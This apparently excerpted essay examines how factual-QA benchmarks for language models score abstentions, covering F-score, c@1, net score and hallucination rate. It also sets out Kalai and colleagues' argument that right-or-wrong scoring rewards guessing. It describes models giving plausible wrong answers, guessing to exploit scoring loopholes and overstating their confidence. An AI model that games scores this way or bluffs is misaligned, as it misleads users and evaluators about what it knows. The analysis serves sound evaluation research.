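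F = 2 × A × C / (A + C)

A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempts right needs an overall accuracy of only about 19% to get the same F-score. Among the 2024 models in the paper, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and left 1.0% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and left 35.0% unattempted. Their F-scores were 38.4% and 35.0%, a gap of about three points, compared with more than nine points in accuracy.

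### When a guess raises the F-score

If a model gets K answers right in V attempts at N questions, the F-score simplifies to

F = 2K / (N + V)

Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and a right answer also adds 2 to the numerator. If the attempt has a probability p of being right, the expected score becomes 2(K + p) / (N + V + 1). The attempt raises the expected score only if p is greater than K / (N + V), which is F/2.

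Wei and colleagues prove part of this, that guessing always helps the F-score when the model is more than 50% sure. Under the F/2 rule, the F-score also encourages less confident guesses, because F/2 is usually well below 50%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the equivalent result for programs that sort items into two classes: the best cut-off is half the highest F-score the program can reach.

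Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score was 35.0%, so F/2 was 17.5%. If it had guessed on every question it left unattempted and got 20% of them right, its F-score would have risen to 35.9%. It would have given 7 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones per 100 questions in the test.

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score without this loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, a non-attempt earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 9, a guess raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. Someone has to choose the penalty, but the confidence level above which guessing helps no longer depends on how well the model did on the other questions.

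### The hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a measure that looks only at what a model does when it fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all responses that are not correct

The rate's denominator includes partial answers and non-attempts. The rate comes from the company's knowledge test, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test also has a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

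The hallucination rate can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

In autumn 2026, the company's figures for leading models varied widely. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also affects the rate, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

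A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the same page, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But when it gave an answer, it was right about 87% of the time.

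The rate is high because Fable 5.2 has so few wrong or declined answers that the 12% of questions it gets wrong make up more than half of them. The same effect appears in Epstein's test of Australian clinical rules. Claude Fable 5.1 never declined, so its rate by this formula would be 100%, while Claude Haiku 5.5's would be about 55%, even though Haiku answered more questions incorrectly (about 25%, compared with 16% for Fable 5.1).

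A model's rate can even rise because it has learned more answers. Suppose a model answers 2,370 of 3,000 questions correctly and 360 incorrectly, and declines 270. Its rate is 57.1% (360/630). If it learns the answers to 30 of the declined questions, its rate rises to 60% (360/600), although it makes no new mistakes.

This can affect a prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The example model's results on this test would add 10.04 points to its index score before it learned the 30 answers and 10.00 afterwards.

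The rate is more informative when accuracy stays about the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. That means many wrong answers had become abstentions or partial answers without a matching loss of right ones. (The company changed the question set in October, so these figures aren't comparable with the later ones.)

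### When a failure looks like caution

All of these measures assume that a model without an answer chose not to give one. If an analyst treats the irrelevant outputs in the two-model example as abstentions, the results are as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 48% | 58.5% |
| F-score | 60% | 60% |
| c@1 | 67.2% | 61.4% |
| Net score | 36 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 23.1% | 88.0% |

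The F-scores are equal because the models differ only in the 350 extra hard questions that Model 2 answered, and it got 30% of those right, which is exactly F/2. Model 1 now looks better on the other three measures, and its hallucination rate makes it seem far more careful.

But Model 1's 400 irrelevant outputs may all be lists of further questions. A model that wrote only such lists would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of zero, which is better than the net score of any model with more wrong answers than right ones. Its F-score and c@1 would both be zero because it got nothing right, but these two measures still give Model 1 credit for caution it may not have shown.

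SimpleQA's definitions allow this mistake. A paragraph on how the Electoral College works neither names the first president nor contradicts the reference answer, so it counts as "not attempted", as does an output cut off before its answer. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, use the same definitions for questions in nine languages. They raised the length limit for reasoning models to 8,192 tokens to prevent truncation, which also makes unfinished answers less likely to be counted as abstentions. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) also groups admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim into one class.

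A relevant answer can also count as "not attempted". If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, SimpleQA's judge must mark "around 100k" as not attempted, although it is the kind of answer requested. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reply "Malia" counts as incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. These rules are reasonable for rewarding candour, but they mean that the share of attempted questions is not R.

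If a test sorts outputs into four classes (correct, incorrect, abstention and other irrelevant output), the analyst can limit the credit for declining to real abstentions. Suppose that 100 of Model 1's 400 irrelevant outputs are abstentions and the analyst counts the other 300 as wrong answers. Model 1's c@1 then falls from 67.2% to 52.8%, and its F-score falls from 60% to 50.5%. If all 50 of Model 2's irrelevant outputs are abstentions, Model 1 needs at least 280 real abstentions to stay ahead of Model 2 on c@1.

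### Questions that a model should decline

Whether an abstention deserves credit also depends on the question. Two of the 15 models in the statistics test *Beyond Accuracy* differed sharply in how often they declined to answer its 73 multiple-choice questions:

| | GPT-5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| Incorrect | 9.6% | 21.9% |
| No conclusion | 19.2% | 0% |
| No response | 4.1% | 0% |

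GPT-5 had the lowest share of wrong answers of any model in the study. When it gave an answer, it was right 87.5% of the time, which was also the highest rate. The rate for Grok 4.3 was 78.1%.

When models reached no conclusion, the missing information was usually in an image or an earlier question. Of the 73 questions, 24 included an image. The researchers sent each question separately, and seven questions on one exam needed an earlier result that they didn't repeat. At least four of those seven were multiple-choice. Grok 4.3 answered them anyway, and any correct answers raised its accuracy even though the prompt lacked the information needed to work them out.

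Which of the two models ranks first depends on the measure. Grok 4.3 leads on the F-score, 78.1% to 76.0%, while GPT-5 leads on c@1, 80.0% to 78.1%, even if its three blank responses earn no credit. Both gaps amount to only one or two questions, so neither is good evidence that one model is better. The difference in behaviour is much clearer, since GPT-5 gave 7 wrong answers and Grok 4.3 gave 16.

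A fairer test would score unanswerable questions separately, as with questions that offer no valid option. On an answerable question, an abstention may show only that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Whether accuracy scores reward guessing

Older models often failed to answer. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues sorted replies from several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. As models became larger and had more training to follow instructions, they avoided fewer questions but gave plausible wrong answers much more often. In the terms used here, R rose, but part of the increase consisted of wrong answers.

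*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary test scores encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an abstention may still score below a fair reply that contains invented facts. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the researchers conclude that a few extra tests for hallucination won't be enough and that the main benchmarks need to change.

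Their proposal is to state a confidence target, t, in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams already deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so.

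In the two-model example, if Model 1's irrelevant outputs count as abstentions, Model 2 scores higher with any target below 30% and Model 1 scores higher with any target above 30%. At 90%, both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

#### Objections to the argument

The paper shows mathematically that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but not that this scoring is the main reason models guess. It doesn't compare the same model trained under both kinds of scoring. Developers of leading models also compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Accuracy-only scoring may push models towards guessing, but developers evidently still have a lot of control over how much their models guess.

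A confidence target also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. When Wei and colleagues asked models from 2024 to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. An overconfident model would keep guessing on questions it should decline. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and compared how often each model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the two figures were roughly equal, so how often it repeated an answer was a usable estimate of its chance of being right, even though its stated confidence was too high.

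Some users would also rather have a best guess than no answer, for example if they can easily check it. Kalai and colleagues allow for this, since a model should always guess when the target is zero. They accept that the right penalty depends on the use, but argue that stating any target is fairer than leaving the model to infer one. They accept too that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too crude, because a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Their analysis leaves out nonsensical outputs, which they say the best models rarely produce. For weaker models, a benchmark that adopted their scoring would need a separate class for irrelevant outputs, or those outputs would score the same as abstentions.

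A target in the prompt is one more instruction that a model can fail to follow. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates. Each was relevant to the question but wrong, and the model may also have failed to follow the instruction, unless it was overconfident.

Running the same questions at several targets would help separate these explanations. If a model declines as rarely at 90% as at 50%, and many of its answers are wrong, it is either ignoring the target or far too confident. Asking it separately for its confidence in each answer could show which. If it often answers when its stated confidence is below the target, it is failing to follow the instruction.
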